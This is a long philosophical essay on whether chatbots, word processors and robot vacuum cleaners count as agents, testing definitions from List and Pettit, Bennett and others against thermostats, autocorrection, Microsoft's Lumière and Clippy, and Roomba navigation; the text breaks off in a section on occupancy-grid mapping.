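# Are Chatbots, Word Processors and Robot Vacuum Cleaners Artificial Agents?

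## What makes something an agent on a representation-based definition?

In the broadest philosophical sense, an agent is anything that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry starts from this idea and then presents the standard theory of action, on which a movement counts as an action because the agent's own mental states cause it. People are the model case, and most philosophers would add at least some animals. An artificial agent would be a machine or program that qualifies as an agent, but there is no agreement on which ones do.

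A word processor turns keystrokes into text on a screen, a robot vacuum cleaner turns sensor signals into wheel movements, and a chatbot turns typed messages into replies. All three do this by running a program. Yet hardly anyone calls a word processor an agent, while roboticists freely call robots agents and software companies use the word for products they build on chatbots. Either people mean something more by "agent" than a thing that turns input into output, or they are using the word carelessly.

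Textbooks in artificial intelligence (AI) tend to count many things as agents. In *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) list teachers, football clubs, bacteria, robots, thermostats and user interfaces as examples. They also ask whether a book or even a single word might be an agent, since a book can convince people of things. A word processor is largely user interface, so it would qualify too. The list is therefore little help in distinguishing chatbots, word processors and robot vacuum cleaners, which is one reason to consider a definition based on what goes on inside a system.

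### The List–Pettit definition

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit put forward such a definition in 2011, in a book about group agents, meaning organisations such as companies, courts and states. They wanted to show that an organisation can be an agent over and above its members, so they needed conditions that something without a brain could meet. They gave three, and *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) presents these as necessary and jointly sufficient: whatever lacks one of them is not an agent, and whatever has them all is. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates the conditions for machines as well as organisations. An intentional agent is an entity in some environment that has

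- representational states, which encode its "beliefs" about the way things are;
- motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals", the way it would like things to be;
- a capacity to interact with that environment on the basis of both, so that it pursues its goals in line with its beliefs.

List gives the example of going to the kitchen for tea. He goes because he believes that there is tea in the kitchen and he wants to drink some. Both the belief and the desire are needed to explain the action. If he had wanted tea but not believed there was any in the kitchen, he might have gone to a shop instead, and the belief alone would not have made him get up.

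The "beliefs" and "desires" in List's definition can be very simple, and the system does not need emotions, hopes or a capacity for moral reasoning. Its "hardware" can be biological, electronic or social. But it must actually have these states. For List, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, provides good evidence of agency but does not define it.

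The book's motivating example is a robot that sets fallen objects upright. In Pettit's description, when the robot meets a bottle lying on its side, it has to approach on wheels and use some mechanism to grasp and lift the bottle, fitting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. Because the goal stays the same while the situations vary, something inside the robot has to vary with the situations, or its movements would succeed only by luck. This argument for representations does not assume that the robot has an inner life.

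The definition is less clear about how simple a machine can be and still count as an agent. List mentions a robotic floor cleaner as a system with only limited capacities, and remarks that some of the weaker systems might be better regarded as advanced tools than as genuinely autonomous agents. He does not say which condition such a tool would fail. Deciding whether a particular device is an agent requires more precise versions of all three conditions.

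### Representation: maps and triggers

A representation is an inner state that stands for some condition of the world, can be wrong about it, and guides what the system does. A tree's rings vary with past rainfall, but the tree does not use them, so they are not representations for the tree.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) argues that attributing beliefs to a creature is useful only if the creature can be mistaken or ignorant. If it could be neither, "the creature believes that it is raining" would be true exactly when it was raining, and talk of the creature's belief would add nothing to talk of the weather. By contrast, suppose List walks to the kitchen for tea, not knowing that someone else has finished it. We need his belief that there is tea in the tin to explain why he goes, because the tin is empty.

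It can be hard to say whether a system has made an error. Bennett imagines an animal that snaps at flies and occasionally at a fly-sized bit of bark blown past by the wind. It may mistake the bark for a fly, or it may correctly register each time that something small and dark is going by. Bennett would look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it is after flies, and the snap at the bark was a mistake. If it has no other dealings with flies or bark, he thinks that talk of beliefs may not be appropriate to this behaviour.

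A representation differs from a trigger in the way that a town map differs from a doorbell circuit. People can use the same map to find the station or the hospital, and the map doesn't determine where they go. It can also be out of date and show a bridge that no longer exists. A doorbell circuit closes when somebody presses the button, and then the bell rings. The closed circuit correlates with the presence of a visitor, but it has only one cause and one effect, so saying "the bell thinks that someone is there" adds no information. Bennett gives the example of an animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. One sentence about stimulus and movement covers everything the animal does, so attributing a thought about food to it would explain nothing more.

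Under Bennett's remedy, which he calls the unity condition, ascribing beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that would otherwise look unrelated. An animal may run, swim, climb and dig in response to various smells and sounds, and these episodes may have nothing in common except that the animal gets food where food is available. In that case, we need to mention food to explain what unites them. Bennett accepts that this is a matter of degree, and adds that some things are too low on the scale to qualify. His condition is stricter than the definition of representation above, which a very simple inner state might meet. Philosophical theories of representation differ on how much more to require.

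### Feedback: results that come back

Feedback is information that reaches a system about the effects of its own earlier outputs. A pocket calculator responds to every key press but gets no feedback, because nothing about what people do with its answers returns to it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the difference with two neural networks. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, assigns each picture it receives to a category. The category has no influence on which picture comes next, so AlexNet cannot choose it for its effect on later inputs. DQN, a network that plays Atari video games, makes moves that change the screen, and the changed screen is its next input. DQN can therefore pick a move for the position it leads to, even if the move scores nothing at the time.

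Feedback is useful to a system only if it changes something. Adaptation is a change in what a system does, caused by feedback, that makes the system do better by some standard. In the weaker form of adaptation, the system corrects an action, as when a driver sees that the car is drifting towards the kerb and steers back. In the stronger form, the system revises the rule behind its actions. For example, a driver who finds that a borrowed car always pulls to the left starts to hold the wheel differently, and from then on responds in a new way to the same view of the road.

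People can disagree about which kind of adaptation a definition of agency should require. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) consider a system with a fixed rule that assigns one response to each input. The system adapts all the time if any change of output counts as adaptation, but never if only a change in the rule counts. They conclude that whether a system is adaptive depends on what the person asking has decided to count as adaptation.

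*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adopts the stronger reading and turns it into a test. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter reverses the odds on the cheese and lets the mouse find out over repeated trials, it should switch to the left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could, but it fails the test because it would do nothing different if the pipe were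 wider.

The feedback test is stricter than List's wording. His condition on interaction requires that a system act on the basis of its representations and motivations. A device could do that once without checking the result, for example by taking a reading, launching a projectile at a target and switching itself off. Requiring feedback excludes such a device. It also fits the robot that List and Pettit had in mind, because a robot without feedback would carry on and lift nothing if the bottle slipped from its grip.

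### Motivation: what has to give way

A motivation is an inner state that specifies how things are to be, and the system acts to bring this about. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) defines a belief as a state that represents how things are, and a desire as one that represents a target or ranks several possible targets. Both have content about the world, but when that content doesn't match the world, a belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire calls for changing the world to fit it.

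Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The PhilPapers topic page *desire and motivation* describes beliefs as having a "mind-to-world" direction of fit and desires a "world-to-mind" one. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may end up identical. But if "butter" is on both lists and the shopper has margarine in his basket, the shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should correct his list.

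Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe anything with outputs as if it had a goal. Even a rock might have the goal of rolling down the hill. The definition above excludes the rock because nothing in it sets a target distinct from the rolling. Having a function is not enough to make something an agent either. Butlin notes that a heart can perform its function well or badly and still not be an agent. Bennett finds no sensible answer to what a vending machine's goal could be. It cannot be to take in coins, because the machine does nothing to bring them in.

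In *Representation and Agency*, Shea distinguishes "outcome-directedness", which is a pattern in behaviour, from "goal-directedness", which involves real inner representations that produce the behaviour. A representation-based definition, at least as List reads it, requires goal-directedness.

### A thermostat as a worked example

Philosophers disagree about the thermostat, even though it is simple enough that nobody disputes how it works. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room cools to 19 degrees and off when it warms to 21. In between, it leaves the heating as it is.

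The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued, partly to provoke, that one may ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. In the simplest version, the thermostat has three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In a slightly richer version, it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what the temperature should be. McCarthy was not sure which version was better, but he would use the richer one to deal with faults in the thermometer. He conceded that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs or goals to it.

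The thermostat does fairly well on a representation-based definition. In an old-fashioned model, a metal strip bends as the air cools, and the bend both represents the room's temperature and controls the heating. It can also misrepresent that temperature, as when a thermostat in a cold draught overheats the rest of the house. But the strip may be no more than a trigger, since it has one kind of cause and its only effect is to operate one switch. Bennett grants that thermostats, unlike vending machines, show the bare structure of doing one thing in order to bring about another. He denies that this justifies attributing thoughts and wants to them, because a single mechanism already explains everything they do.

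McCarthy had a partial answer. Thermostats measure temperature in many ways, but a description in terms of beliefs stays much the same across all of them, so it captures something that a description of any one mechanism would miss. This gives a kind of unity to many devices that do one thing, but Bennett asks for a single creature that does many things.

When the heating warms the room, the strip straightens and turns the heating off, so the thermostat's output affects what it does next. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores the thermostat as partly meeting a condition on feedback and revision, because it senses the effect of its own switching but revises nothing. The thermostat also keeps no record of what it has done. By McCarthy's account it has no belief even about whether the heat is on, and it could not tell whether the boiler or the sun had warmed the room.

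When the upstairs rooms in McCarthy's home were too hot, he wondered which thermostat had a false belief. The cause was a stuck valve that kept the controller from shutting off the hot water, and neither thermostat had a false belief. The system did not detect the failure, and McCarthy observed that a more advanced one would know whether its actions had succeeded and would adapt when they had not. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that cools. An existing thermostat would keep turning it on as the room grew colder, so they do not count the thermostat as an agent. However, designers who knew about the odd heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass their test.

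Whether a thermostat passes the motivation test depends on whether its dial setting counts as a goal. When the setting and the room temperature differ, the thermostat changes the room temperature rather than the setting, which is the direction of fit that a goal should have. Abel and colleagues object that one could equally credit a broken thermostat, stuck on 20 degrees, with the goal of 20 degrees. But a working thermostat steers towards 17 degrees when its dial is turned to 17, because it has a part that the stuck one lacks or can no longer use.

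A householder chose the setting, and an engineer decided that the strip should control the boiler. Whether that disqualifies the thermostat depends on whether a goal must have the right history. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought it must. As Butlin explains, Dretske required a system to have learned the link between its inner state and its output, and a thermostat has not learned to turn on the heating. Dennett replied that it is unclear why learning should provide the right history if evolution or design cannot. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement for the sake of argument, but admits that fully justifying it would take more argument. The List–Pettit conditions do not mention history.

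The thermostat is therefore an agent in a very minimal sense if a trigger can be a representation and self-correction is enough for feedback, but not if either test is stricter. Its motivation is less doubtful than its representations or its feedback.

### Intentional agents and moral agents

An intentional agent, which acts on beliefs and desires in the thin sense above, is not necessarily a moral agent, which others can hold responsible for what it does. List sets a much higher bar for moral agency. The entity must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs to make them, and have control over its choice. He thinks non-human animals may be intentional agents but are not moral ones. A company can be both, in his view, since it can have procedures for deciding what is permissible and for acting on the decision, and he sees no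 reason in principle why a machine could not. A robot vacuum cleaner that passed all three tests for intentional agency would still not be to blame for breaking a vase. Passing them would not show that it feels anything either, since the definition does not mention consciousness. The tests can settle whether a device literally acts in pursuit of a goal or is only conveniently described that way.

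### How a chatbot works

A chatbot is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text until the reply is complete.

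The network gets its abilities in two phases. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text. At each point it predicts the next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After pretraining alone, the model continues text of any kind. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions, as if completing an exam paper.

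After pretraining, developers train a language model further to act as an assistant. They show it examples of good replies and use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earned a higher reward. The reward may reflect which of two replies people preferred, or whether a piece of code ran correctly. This phase changes the same weights as pretraining, and the model still gives probabilities for the next token, but they now reflect what a helpful assistant would write.

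In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and only the text in the context window changes during a conversation. The context window is all the text the model can use when it produces its next token. It usually holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and it may also hold documents or search results. When the conversation ends, the model keeps nothing of it. Some chatbots appear to remember a user from week to week, typically because the software has saved notes from earlier conversations and puts them back into the window.

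## Is a word processor an agent?

A word processor takes in keystrokes and changes what is on the screen, which is enough to make it an agent under one widely taught definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that this definition, read broadly, makes every program an agent. It does so if a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, receiving input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting. Anyone who wants to distinguish agents from other programs has to define environment, sensing or acting more narrowly.

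In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition, Russell and Norvig describe a software agent that receives keystrokes and file contents and acts by displaying things on a screen and writing files. That description also fits a word processor. They grant that one could view even a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when somebody enters 2 + 2, although this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. On that view, the only question about a word processor is whether it is useful to analyse it as an agent. Franklin and Graesser wanted the answer to depend more on the program itself.

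### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent, or "agent" for short, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. The system must do this in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions must affect what it senses later. The agenda may have evolved, like the drives of people and animals, or come from a designer, like the goals of software agents. The definition is very broad, and they accept that a thermostat satisfies it.

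Their main example of a program that is not an agent is a payroll program. They exclude it because its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then does nothing until somebody calls it again. The payslips for March, for example, make no difference to the hours it reads in for April. They think most ordinary programs are not agents for one or both of these reasons.

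A typical spell checker fails too, because it goes through the text when the user starts it and then stops. But Franklin and Graesser say that a spell checker that watched the user type and corrected mistakes as they occurred "might well be an agent". Both could do the same job with the same dictionary, so the job does not determine whether a program is an agent.

Word processors now routinely correct spelling as people type, and the two grounds that exclude a payroll program do not clearly exclude them. A word processor may run all day, and its display affects its later input, because the user reads the screen before typing more. The remaining requirement, an agenda, is the least precise part of the definition. Franklin and Graesser allow that an agent may have drives that it does not explicitly represent, and that an observer can infer only from how its parts work together. A representation-based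 definition is stricter because it requires an inner state that sets how things are to be, so applying it requires looking inside the word processor.

### How a word processor works

Most of the time, a word processor waits in a loop for an event such as a key press or a mouse click. When one arrives, the program runs the routine for that event, changes the stored document, redraws part of the screen and goes back to waiting.

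Microsoft Word can store a document's characters in a different order from the one in which people read them. It keeps track of the text with a "piece table", which divides the document into pieces and, according to *piece table*, a description of the Word 97 file format, records where in the file each piece begins. To insert a sentence in the middle of a long document, the program can store the new characters at the end and change the table, without moving everything else. The computer scientist J Moore brought the idea to the Xerox PARC research centre in the 1970s. He recalls in *Structure Sharing and Text Editing* that Charles Simonyi used it there in an editor named Bravo and later in Word.

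A word processor uses the text, the fonts and the paper size to calculate where each line and page should end. A spelling checker looks up each word in a dictionary and marks the ones it does not find. Autocorrection changes the text itself. Microsoft's *AutoCorrect options* describes two parallel lists, one of strings people type and the other of their replacements, so that "youve" becomes "you've". Autocorrection also has rules about capital letters and an option that replaces a misspelt word with the best match in the spelling dictionary.

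### The document and the printed page

It is hard to say what a word processor's stored text would represent, though it seems the obvious place to look for a representation. If the user types "hte", the document contains "hte". The stored text is the document, so there is no other document it could be wrong about, in the way that a town map can be wrong about a bridge. A letter can make a false claim about the world, for example that a tenant owes rent. But that claim is meant for the letter's reader, and the program would break the lines in the same places whether or not the tenant had paid.

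The dictionary is about something outside the program, how people spell English words, and it is wrong about this whenever it leads the program to mark a correctly spelt word as a mistake. However, it doesn't change with the program's surroundings, whereas the robot in List and Pettit's example needs an inner state that varies with the position of the bottle.

Page layout is a better candidate. Wyatt's *Printout Doesn't Match Preview* discusses a user of an older version of Word whose printed page breaks differed from those in the print preview. There are several possible causes. By default, those versions of Word laid out pages using their own internal measurements, which could differ from the printer's. The printer might substitute one font for another. Or someone in the office might have replaced the printer with a newer model while the computer still had the old printer's driver (the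 software that controls a particular printer).

To explain where the preview puts the page breaks in the last case, one has to mention the printer for which the computer still has a driver, not the printer in the room. This is the kind of error Bennett requires for belief. The layout also guides what the program does, since it determines where footnotes go and which page numbers appear in a table of contents. It is therefore a representation of the printed page in the thin sense. It would not satisfy Bennett's unity condition, because a single calculation of line breaks from text and measurements explains everything the program does with the layout. The program also never detects that a page break was wrong, because it receives no information about the printed pages.

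### What autocorrection learns

A user's keystrokes are often reactions to what is on the screen, but a word processor mostly makes no use of this. It handles the letter "e" the same way whether the user liked or hated the last change. Even the undo command normally just restores the earlier text, and the program will make the same change again next time.

Autocorrection can be an exception. Microsoft documents a setting in Word that adds a word to a list of exceptions if the user deletes Word's correction and retypes the original. *Exceptions* describes a similar option in LibreOffice, a free office suite. If the program changes "PC" to "Pc" and the user immediately undoes the change, it adds "PC" to its exceptions and stops changing it.

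When the user rejects a correction, the program stops making it. This is the stronger kind of adaptation, which a thermostat never shows, because the program revises a rule and later responds differently to the same typing. Stopping the correction also brings the program close to passing Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. But it would not notice if the user's preference changed back, since it no longer makes the correction and so gets no more evidence about that preference, and the user has to delete the exception by hand.

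The learning is also crude. WordTips' *Automatic AutoCorrect Exceptions for Beginning Sentences* explains how to stop Word from adding exceptions when someone backspaces. Backspacing once can add an exception for the last word of a sentence, and Word will then never capitalise the word that follows it. Other rejections have no effect. Microsoft's *A word in the AutoCorrect Exceptions list is still corrected in Word* explains that in several older versions, one list of exceptions applied only to corrections from the spelling dictionary, so Word went on correcting any listed word that was also on the AutoCorrect list.

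### Whose goal does a correction serve?

When Word changes "usualy" to "usually", the correction serves the user, who presumably wants to spell properly, and does what the feature's developers intended. It is less clear that the program has a goal of its own, because the two parallel lists do not specify correct spelling as a target. If a colleague adds an entry that replaces "usually" with "usualy", the program will introduce the mistake as reliably as it used to correct it.

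Each entry in an autocorrection list looks more like a doorbell circuit, with one cause and one effect, than like a goal. One could reply that the program's goal is to make the text match the list, which has the right direction of fit because the text changes when the two differ. But a thermostat keeps the heating on until the room is warm, whereas autocorrection makes one replacement and moves on. If the user restores the old spelling, the program has no other way to get the result, and it may add an exception and never try again.

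Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells him. They count both consulting George and obeying him as pursuing the agent's own agenda, though they place this agent on the fuzzy boundary of their definition. A word processor also does what its user tells it, but nothing in it makes it look for instructions the way the agent's drive makes him consult George. If nobody presses a key, it waits. Philosophers disagree about whether a goal that designers build into a machine can be the machine's own, but it is hard to find any goal in an ordinary word processor.

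### Lumière and the Office Assistant

In the 1990s Microsoft tried to build something much more like an agent into its office software. Its researchers began the Lumière project in 1993 to work out what users were trying to do and when they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel, but the Office Assistant that came out of the research also appeared in Word.

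The researchers first studied how well people could do the job. They gave volunteers a set of spreadsheet tasks and told them that an experimental help system would follow what they did. In fact, experts in another room were watching the volunteers' screens and typing the advice. The experts could often work out what a volunteer was trying to do, but they were usually uncertain. Their bad guesses caused problems because volunteers took the advice seriously even when it was wrong, and began to experiment with the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious.

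Lumière made its guesses using a Bayesian network, a model that uses probabilities to link possible causes to their likely effects. The causes included the user's goals and need for help. The effects were user behavior the program could detect, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing the last action.

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that a user wants help 10% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9. He searches through several menus, which is six times as likely if he wants help as if he does not. This raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. Then he pauses. If a pause is three times as likely when he wants help, and the two clues are otherwise independent, the odds rise to 18 to 9, or about 67%. If the threshold for offering help is 50%, a small window appears after the pause but not before it. In the real prototype,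 the user could move the threshold with a slider, and older actions counted for less as new ones came in.

Horvitz and colleagues' prototype also recorded which tasks the user had completed and which help topics he had read, and it could use this record to revise its probabilities. If the user ignored the window, it disappeared with a short apology, and the prototype did not offer help again until the most likely topics had changed.

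The prototype does far better on the three tests than autocorrection does. Its probabilities look more like representations than simple signals, because they stand for something in the world and can be wrong. They also affect which advice appears, whether it appears unasked, and which topics the prototype recommends for reading at the end of a session. The prototype also adjusted to what users did in response to it. Motivation is harder to establish. The probabilities represent the user's goals, but a system can represent a goal without having it, just as a detective can know what a burglar wants without wanting it. A better candidate for having motivation is an experimental version that weighed the benefit of help against the disruption of interrupting the user, because a ranking of outcomes that determines what a system does is close to what List means by a desire.

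Most of this was missing from Office 97.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of user goals in each program, in less depth |
| Evidence | Patterns of actions over time, combined with the words of any question | A few recent actions, or the words of a question, but not both together |
| Record of the user's skills | Kept between sessions | None |
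| Unasked help | Depended on the probability that the user wanted it | Tips from a separate set of simple rules |

Salon (1997) reported that Microsoft's marketing promised an assistant that anticipated users' needs, while Eric Horvitz, who worked on the underlying technology, played down its intelligence. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that the Bayesian part of the Office Assistant worked only when users asked for help. The Office team added the rules that brought up tips, which the researchers worried would distract people.

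The best-known tip came from Clippy, the animated paper clip that was the Assistant's default character. If a user started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, Clippy said that the user seemed to be writing a letter. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, calls this "really the mistake" in his memoir *Hardcore Software*. He also thinks the artificial intelligence of the time was not good enough to decide when to interrupt. He was hurt when the Microsoft researcher behind the Bayesian technology told a journalist that the product had not used enough of it, but the researcher seems to be right. The tip was a fixed response to "Dear", and Office 97 left out the method Lumière used to decide when to offer help, so Clippy's failure is weak evidence against that method. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001 (Fortune, 2016) and dropped it with Office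 2007 (BGR, *What Happened To Clippy?*). Word now has assistants built on language models.

### What would have to be added

The main thing an ordinary word processor lacks is a state that specifies how the document should be and that the program keeps working towards. Such a state would be easy to add. Suppose a programmer writes a command that keeps a letter to one page. The program stores this target and calculates the layout. If the letter runs on to a second page, the program narrows the margins and recalculates, then reduces the line spacing, and so on until the letter fits. If the user adds a paragraph, the program starts again.

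This program would have a target, a representation of the letter's length, and information about the effect of each change. It would be an agent in at least the minimal sense in which a thermostat may be one, and it would have more than one way to reach its goal. But it would check its own layout, not the printed pages. If the printer substituted a wider font, the letter could run on to a second sheet even though the program had recorded that it fit. To correct for this, the program would need the printer to report how many sheets it used.

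Useful assistance requires much more. Horvitz (1999) recommended that software that assists people should remember its recent interactions with them and keep learning about their goals. Bennett's unity condition makes different demands, and the one-page program might come closer to meeting them if it also suggested sentences to cut, switched to larger paper and asked whether a table could go in a separate enclosure. These actions have little in common except that each could get the letter on to one page.

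## Is a robot vacuum cleaner an agent?

A robot vacuum cleaner seems a much better candidate for agency than a word processor, which deals only with what its user gives it. The vacuum cleaner has to find its way around a room that nobody has described to it, often while its owner is out. But some robot vacuum cleaners build a map of the room while others keep almost no record of it, and someone watching one may not be able to tell which kind it is.

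### Two cleaners in a two-square world

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. The cleaner senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing.

The simplest program for this cleaner vacuums its square if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Russell and Norvig call it a simple reflex agent because it reacts only to what it is currently sensing. It can sense only four situations (either square, clean or dirty), so a four-line table describes everything it does. Once both squares are clean, it moves back and forth between them forever.

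They point out that a better cleaner would do nothing once it was sure that both squares were clean. This takes some memory. Suppose the program has an entry for each square, blank at the start, and updates the entry for the square the cleaner is in. If both entries are "clean", the cleaner stops. Otherwise it follows the reflex rule. When both squares are dirty and the cleaner starts in A, the two programs compare as follows.

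| Step | Sensed | Reflex cleaner | Cleaner with memory | Contents of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, dirty | Sucks | Sucks | A dirty, B blank |
| 2 | A, clean | Moves right | Moves right | A clean, B blank |
| 3 | B, dirty | Sucks | Sucks | A clean, B dirty |
| 4 | B, clean | Moves left | Stops | A clean, B clean |

The two cleaners do exactly the same thing for three steps, but by the third step they already differ internally. The second cleaner is in B and has an entry that stands for the condition of A. This entry affects whether the cleaner stops, and it can be wrong. If somebody drops crumbs on A at this point, the cleaner will finish B and stop, leaving the crumbs. The reflex cleaner cannot make this mistake, because nothing in it stands for a square that it isn't in. Its dirt signal only responds to the square it is in, much as a doorbell circuit responds to its button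 being pressed.

The reflex cleaner would also find the crumbs on its next pass, so a representation is not always an advantage. It helps when the cleaner should avoid unnecessary moves and clean squares stay clean. Russell and Norvig recommend that the cleaner occasionally check squares that can get dirty again.

They also consider a reflex cleaner that can sense dirt but not its own location. If its rule is to move left whenever its square is clean, and it starts in A, the left square, it will never reach B. If it flips a coin to choose a direction instead, it will reach the other square in two tries on average. The first widely sold robot vacuum cleaner used randomness for much the same reason.

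### Robots that bounce

The American company iRobot launched the Roomba in September 2002. Jones (2020), one of its inventors, recalls in *Don't Fear the Robot* that people told the team to program the robot to remember where it had been and not go there again. But to do this, a robot must be able to sense its position, and around 2000 a system for that would have added more than $1,000 to its cost. So the Roomba had to clean a floor without any information about its location.

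Jones explains the basic program with two "behaviours" that run at the same time. Cruise uses no sensor input and sends the motors a command to drive forward. Escape does nothing until the bumper hits something, then sends a command to turn the robot away from the side of the collision. If both send commands at once, Escape has priority. A robot with only these two behaviours drives until it bumps into something, turns until the way is clear and drives on, eventually covering the whole floor.

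Jones and Mass (2004) describe the full method in *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, a patent filed three months before the launch. The robot starts with an outward spiral, then alternates between following walls and bouncing off them in random directions. Following walls helps it get through narrow passages into rooms it might otherwise miss. Jones and Mass estimate that purely random motion takes about five times as long as a systematic path to cover 98% of an empty room.

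The robot in the patent has 256 bytes of working memory, enough for two or three sentences of text. It stores things like how far it has travelled, which behaviour is in control, and the average distance between bumps. That average is the closest thing it has to a representation of the room. If the average is low, the robot is probably in a confined space, such as between the legs of a chair, and it follows the edges to get out.

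The program also starts a spiral after 20 feet without a bump, which takes about 20 seconds, because the robot may be stuck with its wheels spinning. In a large empty hall, the robot would do this while moving freely. One could call this a mistake about being stuck, or say that the robot had correctly registered 20 feet without a bump. Bennett's example of an animal that snaps at bark raises the same difficulty, and he advised looking at the rest of the behaviour.

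The robot's other behaviour gives some support to the first description. If the brush jams, the robot turns it off for 13 seconds and makes several sharp turns. If something holds the bumper in for five seconds, the robot makes one sharp turn. These responses and the spiral have little in common except that they all tend to free a trapped robot, so Bennett's unity condition gives some reason to attribute to the robot a goal of getting free. But the program has no single state that represents being stuck, only separate counters and timers with separate responses. That isn't enough for agency on a definition like List's, which requires inner representations of a goal.

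Jones says that when observers tell him what the Roomba is thinking, they always imagine intentions and intricate plans that it neither has nor needs. The designers had a commercial reason to encourage this impression, because users think a robot works better if its movements look deliberate. Jones and Mass therefore list "perceived effectiveness" as one of three measures of a cleaning robot's success. So the fact that a Roomba looks purposeful is poor evidence that it has a purpose.

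Cost was one reason for doing without a map, and Rodney Brooks's approach to robotics was another. Mechanical Engineering (2009) describes how Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, took animals as his models when most researchers thought that an intelligent robot needed a complex model of the world. Ants find food and bring it home by following a few simple rules, and Brooks built robots by layering rules of that kind. The Roomba's commercial success showed that a robot can vacuum without a complex model of the world. But under a definition that requires representations, a robot can do its job well and still not be an agent.

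### Robots that map

On 16 September 2015, iRobot (2015) announced the Roomba 980, its first consumer robot with a map. According to the company, the 980 builds the map as it cleans and tracks its position until it has covered a whole floor of the home. In open areas it moves in parallel lines. Earlier Roombas had moved more or less at random, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015).

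A robot mapping an unfamiliar room needs to know where it is to put a table leg in the right place on the map, but it needs the map to know where it is. It can get a first estimate of its position by counting the turns of its wheels, but wheels slip, and the errors add up. Jones and Mass describe an earlier robot, Cye, that relied on this method alone and had to keep returning to a fixed spot to correct itself. If its wheels slipped too much, it could get lost without detecting it.

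The solution is to make both estimates together, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The robot uses its estimated position to add landmarks to the map, and when it sees a landmark again, it uses the map to correct that estimate. The 980 looks for landmarks with a low-resolution camera. CIO's *iRobot’s new Roomba 980 vacuum features room-mapping technology and Wi-Fi* explains that the camera picks out distinctive patterns of light and dark, while a competing robot, the Botvac Connect, measures its surroundings with lasers from a spinning turret.

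This gives the robot a representation of itself as well as of the room. Each can be wrong independently of the other. For example, a robot with a perfect map may place itself at the wrong point on it.

### How a grid stores a room

iRobot did not say in its announcement how the 980 stores its map. One standard way is an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small squares, or cells, and gives each cell a probability that something is blocking it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* traces the idea to the laboratory of the roboticist Hans Moravec. His robots used a cheap sonar sensor, developed for cameras, whose beam was 30 degrees wide. An echo showed roughly how far away an object was, but not exactly where. Moravec's group therefore stopped trying to map objects and mapped locations instead, letting each cell accumulate evidence from many vague readings.

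Suppose a cell starts at 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, meaning that the robot has no information about it. The sensor reads "blocked" 70% of the time when the cell is blocked and 30% of the time when it is free. A "blocked" reading is therefore 7/3 times as likely if the cell is blocked, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3.

- After one reading of "blocked", the odds are 7 to 3, a probability of 0.7.
- After a second, independent reading of "blocked", they are 49 to 9, a probability of 49/58, or about 0.84.
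- A reading of "free" multiplies the odds by 3/7, which takes them back to 7 to 3 and the probability to 0.7.

Programs usually store the logarithm of the odds so they can add instead of multiplying. Here each "blocked" adds about 0.85 and each "free" subtracts the same amount.

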